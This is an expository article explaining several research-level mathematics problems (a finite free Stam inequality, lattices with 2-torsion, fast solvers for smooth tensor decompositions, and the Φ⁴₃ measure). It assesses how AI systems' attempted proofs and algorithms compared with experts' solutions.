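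The inequality has several consequences for the roots of polynomials and for free probability. Along the heat flow, the logarithm of the discriminant grows at a rate proportional to Φₙ. Garza-Vargas and colleagues used this fact to derive Gribinski's conjecture from the Stam inequality. They used similar methods to show that differentiating a polynomial and rescaling the roots to their original variance never increases its Fisher information, provided that Φₙ includes the constant from their definition.

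They also recovered Voiculescu's free Stam inequality by letting n go to infinity, but had to use entropy because the limit of Φₙ is hard to control directly. Tiny movements of many roots can change Φₙ substantially while barely affecting the discriminant.

It is less clear how far the inequality extends beyond sums of squares. *Spectral Structure in Finite Free Information Inequalities and p-Stam Phase Transitions* (2026) studies versions that measure the scores with other powers p. It conjectures that, for every degree of three or more, they hold exactly when p is greater than 1 and at most 2. A computer search found violations for p above 2.

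### Why ChatGPT's plan could not work

Only one answer in the organisers' tests attempted the general case n ≥ 4. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced it under the prompt that discouraged internet use. After three pages of standard facts, the model tried to follow Blachman's proof, as the human authors had done. This required a replacement for the joint distribution of X and Y, and the model looked for one in the random matrix A + UBUᵀ.

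In the comments that Abouzaid and colleagues published, Srivastava says the next steps did not make sense to him. ChatGPT gathered some facts about r = p ⊞ₙ q for large x, far from the roots. It then claimed that one could compute Φₙ(r) from the residues of (r′/r)′ at the roots of r. The residue at a root γ is the coefficient of 1/(x − γ) in the function's expansion near γ. But (r′/r)′ is the derivative of a rational function, and the expansion of such a derivative never has a 1/(x − γ) term. The residues are therefore all zero and can't be used to compute Φₙ(r). ChatGPT asserted that a calculation with residues would finish the proof, but gave no details.

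Srivastava also had two objections to the plan as a whole. It used only the scores of r, not those of p and q, so it had no way to compare the three Fisher informations. It also didn't use the fact that the convolution keeps real roots real, although the inequality is false for polynomials in general. The cubic formula gives a counterexample. The polynomials x³ − 2x + 1 and x³ + x + 1 combine to x³ − x + 2, and x³ + x + 1 has only one real root. If we extend the definition of Φ₃ to complex roots, the left-hand side of the inequality is about −5.8 and the right-hand side about −1.7. An argument that never used real roots would have proved the inequality for this pair too, where it is false.

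## Question 7: closed manifolds and lattices with elements of order two (Shmuel Weinberger)

Some uniform lattices in semisimple Lie groups contain an element of order two. Shmuel Weinberger, a topologist at the University of Chicago, asked whether such a lattice can be the fundamental group of a closed manifold whose universal cover has the same rational homology as a point. The answer is no.

Fowler had proved the same for elements of odd order in the thesis *Poincare Duality Groups and Homology Manifolds* (2009), which Weinberger supervised. The remaining case, like question 4, was a known problem, and Weinberger had listed it as open in *Existential Problems*, a chapter of his book *Variations on a Theme of Borel* (2022). He settled it with Sylvain Cappell and M. Yan in a proof about a page long.

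### Fundamental groups and universal covers

The fundamental group of a space is π₁, the first of the homotopy groups from question 5. Its elements are the loops that start and end at a chosen point, up to continuous deformation, and the product of two loops is the loop that follows the first and then the second. A loop on a circle is determined, up to deformation, by how many times it goes round and in which direction, so the fundamental group is the integers. For a torus, the surface of a doughnut, it consists of pairs of integers.

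The universal cover of a space is the space unrolled until every loop in it can shrink to a point. A circle unrolls to a line and a torus to a plane. The fundamental group acts on the universal cover, and gluing together the points it moves to one another gives back the original space. For the circle, the integers act on the line by whole-number translations. The fundamental group's action is always free, meaning that only the identity fixes any point.

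A space is contractible if it can shrink to a point within itself, and aspherical if its universal cover is contractible. The circle and the torus are aspherical because their universal covers are the line and the plane, which are both contractible. The ordinary sphere is not aspherical, because it is its own universal cover and is not contractible.

### Lattices with and without torsion

A standard example of a semisimple Lie group is the group of orientation-preserving isometries, or rigid motions, of the hyperbolic plane. A lattice in this group is uniform if its elements can move some bounded region so that the copies cover the plane. In general, a lattice Γ in G is uniform if the quotient of G by Γ is compact. Torsion means non-identity elements of finite order. A half-turn, for example, is 2-torsion because doing it twice gives the identity.

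Let S be the surface of a doughnut with two holes. Its universal cover is the hyperbolic plane, and its fundamental group is a uniform lattice with no torsion. A skewer pushed lengthwise through S, crossing both holes, meets the surface at six points. Rotating S by 180° around the skewer fixes these points, and this half-turn is an isometry if S has a suitably symmetric hyperbolic metric. All the lifts of the half-turn to the hyperbolic plane, together with the fundamental group of S, then form a larger uniform lattice that does contain half-turns.

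Any torsion-free uniform lattice Γ in a semisimple group G is the fundamental group of a closed aspherical manifold. Let K be a maximal compact subgroup of G. The quotient G/K is topologically a Euclidean space. In the example, K consists of the rotations about one point and G/K is the hyperbolic plane. The elements of Γ that fix a given point of G/K form a finite group, because they are a discrete subgroup of a compact group. Since Γ has no torsion, this finite group is trivial, so Γ acts freely on G/K. Dividing G/K by Γ therefore gives a closed manifold with fundamental group Γ and a contractible universal cover.

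If the lattice has torsion, this construction fails because some elements have fixed points, and no other construction can produce a closed aspherical manifold with that fundamental group. P. A. Smith proved that if a group of prime-power order pᵏ acts on a finite-dimensional space with the mod p homology of a point, then its fixed set also has the mod p homology of a point, so it is not empty. An element of order p in the fundamental group of a closed aspherical manifold would therefore fix a point of the universal cover, which is impossible because the fundamental group acts freely there. Weinberger cites Armand Borel's *Seminar on Transformation Groups* (1960) for this theory.

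### Why the rational numbers reopen the question

Homology with rational coefficients ignores any class that becomes zero when multiplied by a positive whole number. A space is rationally acyclic if its rational homology is that of a point. For example, take a sphere and attach a solid ball whose surface wraps around the sphere twice. The sphere gives a nonzero class in integer homology, but twice that class is zero, so it vanishes in rational homology. The space is therefore rationally acyclic but not contractible.

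According to Avramidi (2015), a manifold has a rationally acyclic universal cover exactly when all its higher homotopy groups are torsion. Such manifolds are called rationally aspherical. Smith's theorem does not apply to their universal covers, and some of their fundamental groups contain torsion.

Fowler (2012), in *Finiteness Properties for Some Rational Poincaré Duality Groups*, constructs examples with elements of order n for every finite n. The construction starts with a finite complex (a space built from finitely many cells) whose fundamental group contains an element of order n and whose universal cover is rationally acyclic. Fowler thickens this complex into a manifold with boundary and then glues mirror-image copies together until no boundary remains, a method Mike Davis introduced in 1983.

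Uniform lattices with torsion looked like candidates too, because they satisfy Poincaré duality over the rationals. For a closed orientable manifold of dimension m, this duality matches the homology in degrees i and m − i. The torus, for instance, has homology of ranks 1, 2 and 1 in degrees 0, 1 and 2. A torsion-free uniform lattice inherits duality from its aspherical manifold. A uniform lattice with torsion contains a torsion-free one of finite index, so it also satisfies duality over the rationals.

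C. T. C. Wall asked in 1979 whether every group with Poincaré duality over the integers is the fundamental group of a closed aspherical manifold. Davis later asked a version for other coefficients, and Fowler's thesis extended that version to groups with torsion. Lattices were the natural test of whether every group with rational Poincaré duality is the fundamental group of a closed manifold whose universal cover is acyclic over the rationals.

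### Odd torsion and the limits of Euler characteristics

Euler characteristics alone rule out many lattices. The Lefschetz number of a map is the alternating sum of its traces on the homology groups. If a map from a finite complex to itself has no fixed points, its Lefschetz number is zero. The half-turn of S has traces 1, −4 and 1 in degrees 0, 1 and 2, so its Lefschetz number is 1 − (−4) + 1 = 6, which equals the number of fixed points.

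Suppose the larger lattice were the fundamental group of a finite complex X with a rationally acyclic universal cover. Then X would have a double cover Y with the same rational homology as S, and swapping the two sheets of Y would act on that homology as the half-turn does on S. The swap would therefore have Lefschetz number 6, but it has no fixed points, so its Lefschetz number must be 0. This contradiction shows that X cannot exist. Fowler proves in general that such a complex can exist only if each such fixed set has Euler characteristic zero.

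This obstruction is easy to avoid. Let N be a closed hyperbolic three-dimensional manifold, and let the half-turn act on S × N by moving only the S coordinate. The fixed set is six copies of N, which has Euler characteristic zero because it is a closed manifold of odd dimension. The corresponding group is still a uniform lattice with 2-torsion, in a larger semisimple group. Fowler shows that when every component of every fixed set has Euler characteristic zero, there is a finite complex with the required fundamental group and universal cover. An argument that settles all lattices must therefore use a property of manifolds that finite complexes may lack.

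Fowler's thesis uses the symmetric signature. In a closed oriented manifold of dimension 4k, the intersections of 2k-dimensional cycles define a symmetric matrix, and the signature is the number of positive eigenvalues minus the number of negative ones. The symmetric signature also records how the fundamental group acts. It is defined in every dimension and takes values in an algebraic object called an L-group.

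For a manifold, the symmetric signature comes from a homology class that can be computed locally. The assembly map sends such classes to elements of the L-group. The Novikov conjecture implies that this map is injective over the rationals. The conjecture is open in general but known for these lattices.

If a closed manifold with fundamental group Γ and a rationally acyclic universal cover existed, its local class would come from a free action. The action of Γ on G/K gives another local class, and both assemble to the same symmetric signature. A version of injectivity that allows fixed points then implies that the two classes are equal. Fowler compares them near a fixed point of an element of odd order and finds that they differ.

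The comparison depends on how the element rotates the directions perpendicular to its fixed set. In the formula for an isolated fixed point, a plane rotated by an angle θ contributes a factor cot(θ/2). For an element of odd prime order p, θ/2 is a multiple of 180°/p and is never 90°, so none of these factors is zero. An element of order two reverses every perpendicular direction, so θ/2 is 90°, each factor is zero, and the comparison gives no contradiction.

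Weinberger (2017) encountered the same difficulty in *A Fixed Point Theorem for Periodic Maps on Locally Symmetric Manifolds*, which studies maps that return every point to its starting place after a fixed number of steps. Its theorem covers odd periods but only some even ones, because the eigenvalue −1 is an obstacle. The paper also contains a result about degrees that later became half of the answer to question 7.

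### The proof for elements of order two

Cappell, Weinberger and Yan first reduce the problem to a simpler group. By a lemma of Atle Selberg, Γ contains a torsion-free normal subgroup π of finite index. π and an involution (an element of order two) generate a subgroup in which π has index two. If Γ were the fundamental group of a closed manifold with a rationally acyclic universal cover, this subgroup would be the fundamental group of a finite cover, which is also closed and has the same universal cover. They can therefore assume that Γ is generated by π and an involution.

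Let M be the closed aspherical manifold that is the quotient of G/K by π. The involution acts on M by an isometry with a nonempty fixed set F. Suppose X is a closed manifold with fundamental group Γ and a rationally acyclic universal cover, and let Y be its double cover with fundamental group π. The involution acts freely on Y, and the proof compares Y with M.

There is a map from Y to M that matches their fundamental groups and is an equivalence over the rationals. Its degree, the number of times Y covers M counted with signs, is therefore nonzero, but it could conceivably be even, and then the last step would fail. For instance, the complex projective plane has maps to itself of degree 4 that are rational equivalences.

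A map of positive degree d multiplies the intersection form by d. Over the real numbers, rescaling by √d turns the new form back into the old one, so the symmetric signatures of Y and M agree up to sign, whatever the degree. Since the assembly map is injective for π, the local classes also agree up to sign. Each local class includes the fundamental class, which represents the whole manifold in homology. So Y and M represent the same homology class up to sign, and the degree is 1 or −1.

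**Zero for the free action.** Let BΓ be a space with fundamental group Γ and a contractible universal cover. Both Y and M map to BΓ, and the proof compares the images of their fundamental classes modulo 2. The map from Y factors through X, which Y covers twice, so the image of Y's class is twice the image of X's class, which is zero modulo 2. Since Y and M represent the same class up to sign, the image of M's class is also zero.

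**A nonzero class for the isometric action.** To compute the image of M's class directly, Cappell, Weinberger and Yan build a cobordism, a manifold one dimension higher whose boundary consists of M and another manifold. They start with the cylinder M × [0,1] and, at the top end, glue each point outside a thin neighbourhood of F to its partner under the involution. The glued points become interior points, so the remaining boundary at the top is the neighbourhood of F with opposite points on its edge glued together. This is a bundle of real projective spaces over F, and it has the same image in the homology of BΓ as M does.

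For the surface S, the neighbourhood of F consists of six discs. Gluing opposite edge points of a disc gives a projective plane, so S has the same image as six projective planes. Each one gives a nonzero class for the two-element group generated by its own half-turn. These six classes stay separate in BΓ, so their sum is not zero. If we tracked only the involution and ignored π, they would lie in the same group and add up to zero modulo 2.

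Borel's methods give the corresponding fact for any M. In the dimension of M, the homology of the product of F with the classifying space of the two-element group maps injectively into the homology of BΓ. The class of the projective bundle is nonzero there because it contains the fundamental class of F times a nonzero class of the two-element group. M therefore has a nonzero image, which contradicts the previous step.

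A shorter argument avoids the cobordism. A point of F defines a cohomology class on M that takes the value 1 on the fundamental class. Because the involution fixes the point, this cohomology class extends to BΓ, so the image of the fundamental class cannot be zero. The same argument works modulo any odd prime and recovers Fowler's theorem for manifolds.

Together, the odd and even cases show that a uniform lattice in a semisimple group of matrices is the fundamental group of a closed, rationally aspherical manifold exactly when it has no torsion. Uniform lattices with torsion also have rational duality, but it does not come from such a manifold.

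### Gaps in the short proof and its place in a larger programme

The published proof omits several details that a specialist would supply. One is the assumption that the semisimple group is linear, that is, a group of matrices. Selberg's lemma requires this assumption, which is missing from the question, though Weinberger states it in his comments on the AI attempts.

The omission affected a test of automated proof checking in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026). The checker had to justify every step of a proof separately. Because it did not assume linearity, it rejected an AI-written proof for question 7 that experts had accepted. It accepted the proof after Sun supplied a reference solution and the problem's initial conditions.

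Cappell, Weinberger and Yan also misdescribe the top end of the cobordism as the projectivised normal bundle of the fixed set, which has one dimension too few. Their construction gives the correct bundle, whose fibres have one more dimension, so the argument is unaffected.

Their result is also narrower than the problem in *Existential Problems*. Fowler's theorem excludes rational homology manifolds as well, which are spaces with the same local rational homology as Euclidean space. The problem is to reach the same conclusion when all the torsion has even order, but the new proof is written only for manifolds.

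The proof combines older methods. The cobordism argument comes from a 1987 paper by Weinberger, and the degree argument is in his fixed-point paper. Cappell, Weinberger and Yan do not name a larger work that the lemma belongs to, and do not appear to have posted a fuller version by early December 2026.

Question 7 fits a problem that Cappell, Weinberger and Yan had already studied together, which is when a finite group acting on an aspherical manifold must fix a point. A fixed point allows the group to act on the fundamental group by automorphisms. For groups of prime-power order, Smith theory gives the converse. In work from 2020, the three found that the converse fails for every other finite group. Question 7 concerns the group with two elements, but acting on manifolds that are aspherical only over the rationals.

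### AI arguments that would rule out too much

In the organisers' tests, the answers with and without internet access relied on the same false lemma about fixed points. Abouzaid and colleagues published Weinberger's counterexample, a translation of the line. It has no fixed points, but its Lefschetz number, as the AI systems defined it, is −1. The usual theorem says that a map without fixed points has Lefschetz number zero, but it applies to compact spaces, and the line is not compact. The fundamental group of the circle acts on its universal cover, the line, by translations, so an argument that used the lemma to exclude free actions would also exclude the circle.

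Some attempts used a rule that can fail for infinite complexes, even when their rational homology is finite. The rule is that a double cover has twice the Euler characteristic of the space below it. It would prevent an involution from acting freely on a rationally acyclic space, because the space and its quotient would both have Euler characteristic 1. The rule fails for the infinite-dimensional sphere, which is a double cover of infinite-dimensional projective space, because both have rational Euler characteristic 1. Weinberger gives a three-dimensional counterexample, built from infinitely many spheres and balls.

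Google DeepMind's Aletheia system made the same mistake in one of its two proofs, according to *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026). Three experts accepted the other proof. The mistake was hard to detect automatically, and all three simpler checkers that Sun tested accepted the flawed proof.

Weinberger also had a general objection to the AI proofs from the organisers' tests, which used only the facts that X is a finite complex and satisfies Poincaré duality. Fowler's results provide finite complexes with rational duality for some lattices with 2-torsion, including the one obtained from S × N. A proof that used only those two properties would show that these complexes do not exist, so it must contain a mistake.

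The AI agents in Corneli's experiment made the opposite error and answered yes. They chose lattices whose fixed sets have Euler characteristic zero and used Fowler's criterion to obtain a finite complex. They claimed that surgery, a technique for cutting and regluing spaces, could turn this complex into a closed manifold. The first step can work, but the theorem of Cappell, Weinberger and Yan shows that no such manifold exists.

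## Question 10: fitting smooth tensor models to incomplete data (Tamara Kolda)

In question 10, Tamara Kolda of MathSci.ai asked for an algorithm to solve a large system of equations that arises when fitting a smooth model to a tensor with missing entries. She also asked for an analysis of the algorithm's computational complexity, so the question could not be answered by guessing yes or no. Kolda had already developed a method with Johannes Brust of Arizona State University, but the best AI answer in the organisers' tests was faster. Brust and Kolda adopted its main ideas in *Fast and Accurate CP-HIFI Tensor Decompositions* (2026), which a leading journal of scientific computing has accepted.

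### The CP decomposition

The canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition writes a tensor as a sum of products. The tensor T_ijk = a_i b_j c_k, used earlier to illustrate flattening, is a single product. A decomposition of rank r adds up r of them:

T_ijk ≈ A_i1 B_j1 C_k1 + … + A_ir B_jr C_kr.

The factor matrices A, B and C each have r columns. The rank r counts products, unlike the multilinear rank in question 9, which comes from flattenings. According to Kolda (2019), Hitchcock invented the decomposition in 1927, and it reappeared in 1970 in work by Carroll and Chang and by Harshman.

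The separate products are often interpretable. One well-known tensor records how strongly five mixtures of amino acids glow at 61 wavelengths of incoming light and 201 wavelengths of emitted light. It has rank 3, with one product for each chemical component. The columns of one factor matrix are the components' emission spectra, and the columns of another give the amount of each component in each mixture.

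Finding all the factor matrices at once is hard because they multiply one another. Finding one while the others are held fixed is an ordinary least-squares problem, so alternating optimisation solves for each in turn and repeats the cycle until the fit stops improving. The result can depend on the starting guess, so users normally try several.

### Samples taken at unmatched times

*Guaranteed Functional Tensor Singular Value Decomposition* (2021) analyses the gut bacteria of 42 infants over their first two years. The tensor has one index for the infants, one for 50 genera of bacteria and one for 19 sampling times.

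Suppose instead that we record each infant's exact age at each sample and that no two samples share an age. The time index then has 42 × 19 = 798 values, and each infant has data at only 19 of them. The tensor is almost 98% empty, even though no infant missed a visit.

Ordinary CP handles such data badly because it treats the times as unrelated labels. Larsen, Kolda and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Tensor Decomposition Meets RKHS* with 12 noisy curves built from a known rank-3 decomposition. When they sampled all the curves at the same 12 times, CP recovered the factors well. When they added one sample of one curve at a new time, the time factor was wrong at that time, because CP had to estimate three values there from a single sample. Adding one extra sample for each of the 12 curves made the result even worse.

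Larsen and colleagues' method, CP-HIFI (short for "hybrid infinite and finite"), replaces the columns of the time factor with smooth functions of time. Each sample then also gives information about nearby times. In the same experiments, the extra samples did not damage the CP-HIFI factors in this way.

The amino-acid data give a more realistic test, because both kinds of wavelength are continuous. Brust and Kolda kept only some of the 61,305 entries and tried to recover the three components. With 2,500 entries, CP-HIFI and a standard method for missing data both succeeded. With 1,000, the standard method got only one component roughly right. CP-HIFI still worked with 500 entries, less than 1% of the data, although its factors had begun to differ from the true ones.

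### Choosing smooth functions with a kernel

CP-HIFI takes its functions from a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which is built from a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of any two times. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − y)²/2c²), where c sets how quickly the similarity fades. For a fixed y, this kernel is a bell curve centred at y. The space consists of all weighted sums of these curves, together with their limits.

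The space is infinite-dimensional, but if the fit includes a penalty on the function's size in this space, the best-fitting function is a weighted sum of bumps, one centred at each of the n sampled times. This result is called the representer theorem, and it means there are only n weights to find.

Let K be the n × n positive semidefinite matrix of similarities between the sampled times. A function with weights w takes the values Kw at those times, and its penalty is w·Kw. For two times one unit apart and c = 1, K has rows (1, 0.61) and (0.61, 1). A function that equals 1 at both times has a penalty of about 1.2, and one that goes from 1 to −1 has a penalty of about 5.1. The penalty is therefore smaller for functions that change slowly.

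### The system of equations

The next step is to fix the other factor matrices and solve for the time factor, which has the form KW. Here W is an n × r matrix of unknown weights with one column for each function.

For each of the q known entries of the tensor, let k be the row of K for the entry's time, and let z be the vector of r products of the other factors' entries. In the infant example, each product is a number for the infant times a number for the genus. The model predicts the value kWz for that tensor entry.

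This prediction is linear in the nr unknown weights. If we stack the columns of W into a vector w, the prediction is (z ⊗ k)·w. The Kronecker product z ⊗ k lists the vector k multiplied by each entry of z in turn. For example, (2, 3) ⊗ (1, 5) = (2, 10, 3, 15).

Let F be the matrix with one such row for each known entry, and let y be the list of known values. We want the w that minimises

‖Fw − y‖² + λ w·(I ⊗ K)w.

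Here I ⊗ K is a large matrix with r copies of K along its diagonal, so the second term adds up the penalties of the r functions. The number λ sets how much smoothness counts against accuracy. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(FᵀF + λ(I ⊗ K))w = Fᵀy.

This is the system in question 10, with nr equations and nr unknowns. Kolda assumed that the known entries are a tiny fraction of all N entries, and she ruled out any computation whose number of operations grows with N.

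Larsen and colleagues solved an equivalent system directly, by writing out the matrix and eliminating unknowns, and called this step the "main bottleneck" for incomplete data. Computing the matrix takes about qn²r² operations, and solving the system takes about n³r³. With n = 100 time points, r = 10 and q = 100,000 known entries, these are about 10¹¹ and 10⁹ operations. Both steps are repeated for every continuous factor in every cycle.

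### Conjugate gradients and preconditioning

Kolda named preconditioned conjugate gradients as the type of solver in the question. The remaining work was to find a fast way to carry out each step, choose a preconditioner and calculate how much computation the method requires.

The conjugate gradient method solves Ax = b when A is positive definite, meaning all its eigenvalues are positive. The solution is the lowest point of the bowl-shaped function ½x·Ax − b·x. The method moves downhill in a series of directions. Each new direction d satisfies d·Ad′ = 0 for every earlier direction d′, so a step along d doesn't undo the progress made along d′. Each step uses A only to multiply a vector, so there is no need to write A out.

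Without rounding errors, the method needs at most one step for each distinct eigenvalue of A, and it gets close to the solution much sooner if the eigenvalues are bunched together. A preconditioner is a matrix M that resembles A but is easy to invert. Using one doesn't change the solution, but the method then behaves as if the matrix were M⁻¹A, whose eigenvalues are close to 1 if M resembles A closely. For example, if A is diagonal with entries 1, 2, …, 1,000, the plain method may need 1,000 steps, but with M = A it needs only one.

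Smooth kernels make this important. When the two times in the earlier example are 0.1 apart instead of 1, the eigenvalues of K are about 1.995 and 0.005. When many sampled times are close together, some eigenvalues are almost zero, so Brust and Kolda also add a small multiple of the identity, ρI, to the matrix.

### Brust and Kolda's original method

Abouzaid and colleagues' published solution avoids large matrices by using only the rows of F that belong to known entries and never forming even those rows. To multiply F by a vector, it arranges the vector as an n × r matrix X and calculates kXz for each known entry. Multiplying by Fᵀ works similarly in reverse.

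Brust and Kolda also change the basis. They write K = UDUᵀ, where the columns of U are the eigenvectors of K and D is the diagonal matrix of its eigenvalues, and solve for UᵀW instead of W. The smoothness penalty then becomes a diagonal matrix. Their preconditioner keeps only the diagonal of the whole system, so it represents the penalty exactly and the data term approximately. They compute that diagonal from squared matrix entries, again without forming F.

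Each multiplication by FᵀF costs about qnr operations, or 10⁸ in the example. Fifty iterations cost 5 × 10⁹, and Brust and Kolda's cost table allows another 10⁹ for the preconditioner. The total of 6 × 10⁹ is about 17 times lower than the cost of the direct method. (The allowance for the preconditioner is generous, since their formula needs only about qnr operations.)

Their solution contains two small errors. They call the system indefinite, although it is positive semidefinite. In one lemma, they also give the number of operations needed to multiply by F as q(n + r), which is too low, but their table of operation counts uses the correct figure.

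### The shortcut in the AI answer

Kolda judged the best AI answer in the organisers' tests to be correct and better than her own, because it lowered the computational complexity. It used an insight that she had missed and called "obvious in hindsight".

Many known entries share the same time. Brust and Kolda's original method calculates kX separately for each of the 100,000 known entries, but there are only 100 different rows k, so it does each calculation 1,000 times on average. It takes far less computation to calculate KX once (n²r operations) and then multiply the appropriate row by z for each known entry (qr operations in total).

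Multiplying by Fᵀ takes equally few operations if one first adds up the contributions of all the entries at each time and then multiplies by K once. A full multiplication now takes about n²r + qr operations, or 1.1 × 10⁶ instead of 10⁸.

The answer cited no source for this. Kolda knew that AI systems often reproduce existing solutions, so she searched for "subsampled kronecker product matvec" (a matvec is a matrix–vector product). She found the idea in Airola and Pahikkala (2016), *Fast Kronecker product kernel methods via generalized vec trick*.

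That paper is about predicting how the two members of a pair are related, such as whether a drug acts on a protein. The training data cover only some of the possible pairs, and the similarity of two pairs is the similarity of the drugs times the similarity of the proteins. The resulting similarity matrices consist of selected rows and columns of a Kronecker product, as F does.

If the data cover every pair, a standard identity, the "vec trick," replaces one multiplication by a huge Kronecker product with two small matrix multiplications. Airola and Pahikkala extended it to incomplete data. Their algorithm does the first multiplication in full and then calculates only the entries it needs of the second. Applied to F, their theorem gives exactly n²r + qr.

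*Generalized vec trick for fast learning of pairwise kernel models* (Viljanen, Airola and Pahikkala, 2020) compares this with earlier training methods, whose computation grew with the square of the number of known pairs. The new method's computation grows with the number of known pairs times the combined number of drugs and proteins. For 100,000 pairs drawn from 1,000 drugs and 1,000 proteins, that product is 2 × 10⁸, while the square is 10¹⁰.

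Kolda was not sure that this was the only source, and Brust and Kolda later traced the idea to a 2014 paper by Pahikkala that treats almost the same matrix. The argument is only a few lines long, so the AI system could plausibly have recalled the shortcut or worked it out itself, and we can't tell which. The organisers' screening for existing answers can easily miss a result that a system uses without citing.

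The answer's main fault was its lack of citations, since the prompt had asked for the scholarly standards of published literature. It also lacked Kolda's change of basis, but she had not required one. She planned to borrow from the answer and to credit the ideas better than it had.

### The published method

In their paper, Brust and Kolda credit the AI answers for the faster multiplication and for a new preconditioner, which appeared in similar forms in several of the answers.

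The preconditioner is based on the case with no missing entries, where the data term FᵀF equals V ⊗ K² and V is a small r × r matrix that depends only on the other factors. If only a fraction γ of the entries is known, γ(V ⊗ K²) is a natural approximation to FᵀF. The eigenvectors of V ⊗ K² are Kronecker products of the eigenvectors of V and K, so one can invert the approximate system using only the eigenvectors of these two smaller matrices.

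The approximation is right on average if the known entries are a uniform random sample. It is likely to be worse if the gaps are uneven, for example if some infants leave the study early. The method may then need more iterations.

For n = 100, r = 10, q = 100,000 and 50 iterations, the approximate costs, leaving out constant factors, are:

| Method | Operations | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10¹¹ | 10⁸ |
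| Brust and Kolda's original method | 6 × 10⁹ | 10⁷ |
| Published method, with the AI ideas | 6 × 10⁷ | 10⁶ |

Brust and Kolda tested the published method on two fluid simulations, keeping 50,000 entries of each. One was a 199 × 449 × 151 tensor of swirling flow behind an obstacle, so they kept 0.37% of its entries. At rank 25, the published method was more than 253 times as fast as the direct method and reconstructed the flow about equally well. The largest speed-up in the paper is about 500-fold. Conjugate gradients without the preconditioner were still faster than the direct method, but they were slower than the published method and less accurate at higher ranks.

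These speed-ups are measured against the direct solver, so they don't isolate what the AI answers contributed. Operation counts give a rough idea of that contribution. For the swirling flow, each multiplication by FᵀF takes about 90 to 110 times fewer operations than in Brust and Kolda's original method, depending on which factor is being solved for.

Two experts accepted both of the answers to question 10 from Google DeepMind's Aletheia system. Feng and colleagues report that one of these answers reduces the computation further by doing some work in advance, so that the number of operations per iteration no longer depends on q. One way to do this is to add up the r × r matrices zzᵀ over all the known entries at each time, which takes qr² operations. The iterations then no longer need the individual entries, and the total in the example falls to about 2 × 10⁷ operations. Two researchers obtained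 the same theoretical complexity from the public version of Gemini 3 Deep Think by selecting and combining its best outputs.

These sums would also make the direct method's matrix quick to build. In the example, the method would take about 10⁹ operations instead of 10¹¹, which is fewer than Brust and Kolda's original iterative method takes.

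## Question 1: shifting the Φ⁴₃ measure of quantum field theory (Martin Hairer)

The Φ⁴₃ measure is a probability measure from quantum field theory on random fields in three dimensions. Martin Hairer, of EPFL in Lausanne and Imperial College London, asked whether adding a fixed smooth function ψ to such a field changes which events have probability zero. It does for every ψ other than zero, because some event then has probability 1 for the original field and probability 0 for the shifted one. Hairer proved this with Jacopo Peroni by adapting the method of *Singularity of solutions to singular SPDEs* (Hairer, Kusuoka and Nagoji, 2024). SPDEs are stochastic partial differential equations, which describe fields that evolve under random forcing.

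### Fields without values at points

The simplest random field in quantum field theory is the free field, which describes particles that do not interact. On the three-dimensional torus, it is a sum of waves, one for each vector k of three integers. Each wave has an independent normal coefficient with variance roughly 1/(1 + |k|²).

The variance of the field at a single point is the sum of these variances. About R² waves have |k| close to R, and each contributes about 1/R², so the waves with |k| up to N contribute a total proportional to N. This total grows without limit as N increases, so the field has no value at any point. Its average against a smooth function ψ, ∫Φψ, is still finite, because ψ contains very little of the high-frequency waves. An object with such averages but no point values is a distribution, or generalised function.

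In Φ⁴ theory, a fourth power makes the particles interact. The probability density of a field Φ is supposed to be proportional to

exp(−∫(½|∇Φ|² + ¼Φ⁴ − ½CΦ²) dx).

This formula has no literal meaning, because there is no uniform measure on the space of distributions for the density to refer to, and one cannot take the fourth power of a distribution. Renormalisation deals with the fourth power by keeping only the waves up to a cutoff N and letting the constant C depend on N, so that the measures converge as N grows. In three dimensions C = 3c₁ − 9c₂, where c₁ is the expected square of the free field, which grows like N, and c₂ is a further correction that grows like log N. In two dimensions c₁ is the only diverging constant.

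Abouzaid and colleagues describe Φ⁴ theory in two and three dimensions as one of the very few interacting quantum field theories that mathematicians can construct rigorously. In four or more dimensions, the usual construction, which starts from fields on a lattice, produces only non-interacting Gaussian fields, according to *Radial Φ⁴ models in supercritical regimes* (2026).

James Glimm, Arthur Jaffe and Joel Feldman did the early work in three dimensions between 1968 and 1974, using the combinatorics of Feynman diagrams, according to *Perturbation theory for the Φ⁴₃ model* (2023). More recent constructions mainly use stochastic quantisation (Hairer and Steele, 2021), which Giorgio Parisi and Yong-Shi Wu proposed in 1981. This approach obtains the measure as the long-run behaviour of a random evolution. Hairer's theory of regularity structures gave meaning to the equation for this evolution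 in three dimensions, and the proof for question 1 starts from that equation.

### Equivalent and mutually singular measures

Two probability measures are equivalent if they give probability zero to the same events. They are mutually singular if some event has probability 1 under one and 0 under the other, so a single sample is enough to tell them apart. For example, any two normal distributions on the line with positive variance are equivalent, while the uniform distributions on [0,1] and [2,3] are mutually singular.

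With infinitely many variables, small differences in each one can together distinguish two measures with certainty. For example, if we add 1 to every term of an infinite sequence of independent standard normal variables, the law of large numbers implies that the average of the first n terms tends to 1 instead of 0, so the original and shifted measures are mutually singular. If we add 1 to the first variable only, the two measures are equivalent. In general, adding constants a₁, a₂, … to the variables gives an equivalent measure if the sum of the squares aᵢ² is finite and a mutually singular one if it is infinite.

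This is a case of the Cameron–Martin theorem, which *Stable by Construction* (2026) states for all Gaussian measures. A shifted Gaussian measure is always either equivalent to the original or mutually singular with it. For the free field, we measure the shift of each wave in units of that wave's standard deviation, and the condition becomes ∫(ψ² + |∇ψ|²) < ∞. The functions ψ that satisfy it form the free field's Cameron–Martin space. This space contains every smooth function on the torus, so the free field is equivalent to all its smooth shifts.

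Any measure equivalent to the free field has the same property. If μ is equivalent to the free field ν, then the shift of μ is equivalent to the shift of ν, which is equivalent to ν and so to μ. This settles the question in two dimensions, where the Φ⁴ measure on a torus is equivalent to the free field. The argument fails in three dimensions because the Φ⁴ measure is no longer equivalent to the free field.

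### The thresholds 8/3 and 3

Glimm found in 1968 that the interacting theory in three dimensions requires a different space of quantum states from the free theory. For the random fields, this means that the Φ⁴₃ measure and the free field are mutually singular. Specialists regarded this as known long before anyone wrote out a direct proof. Barashkov and Gubinelli gave a self-contained proof in *The Φ⁴₃ measure via Girsanov's theorem* (2020), constructing the measure from a randomly shifted free field. Garban and Kupiainen proved the corresponding statement for a hierarchical version of the model in *Energy field of critical Ising model and examples of singular fields* (2025).

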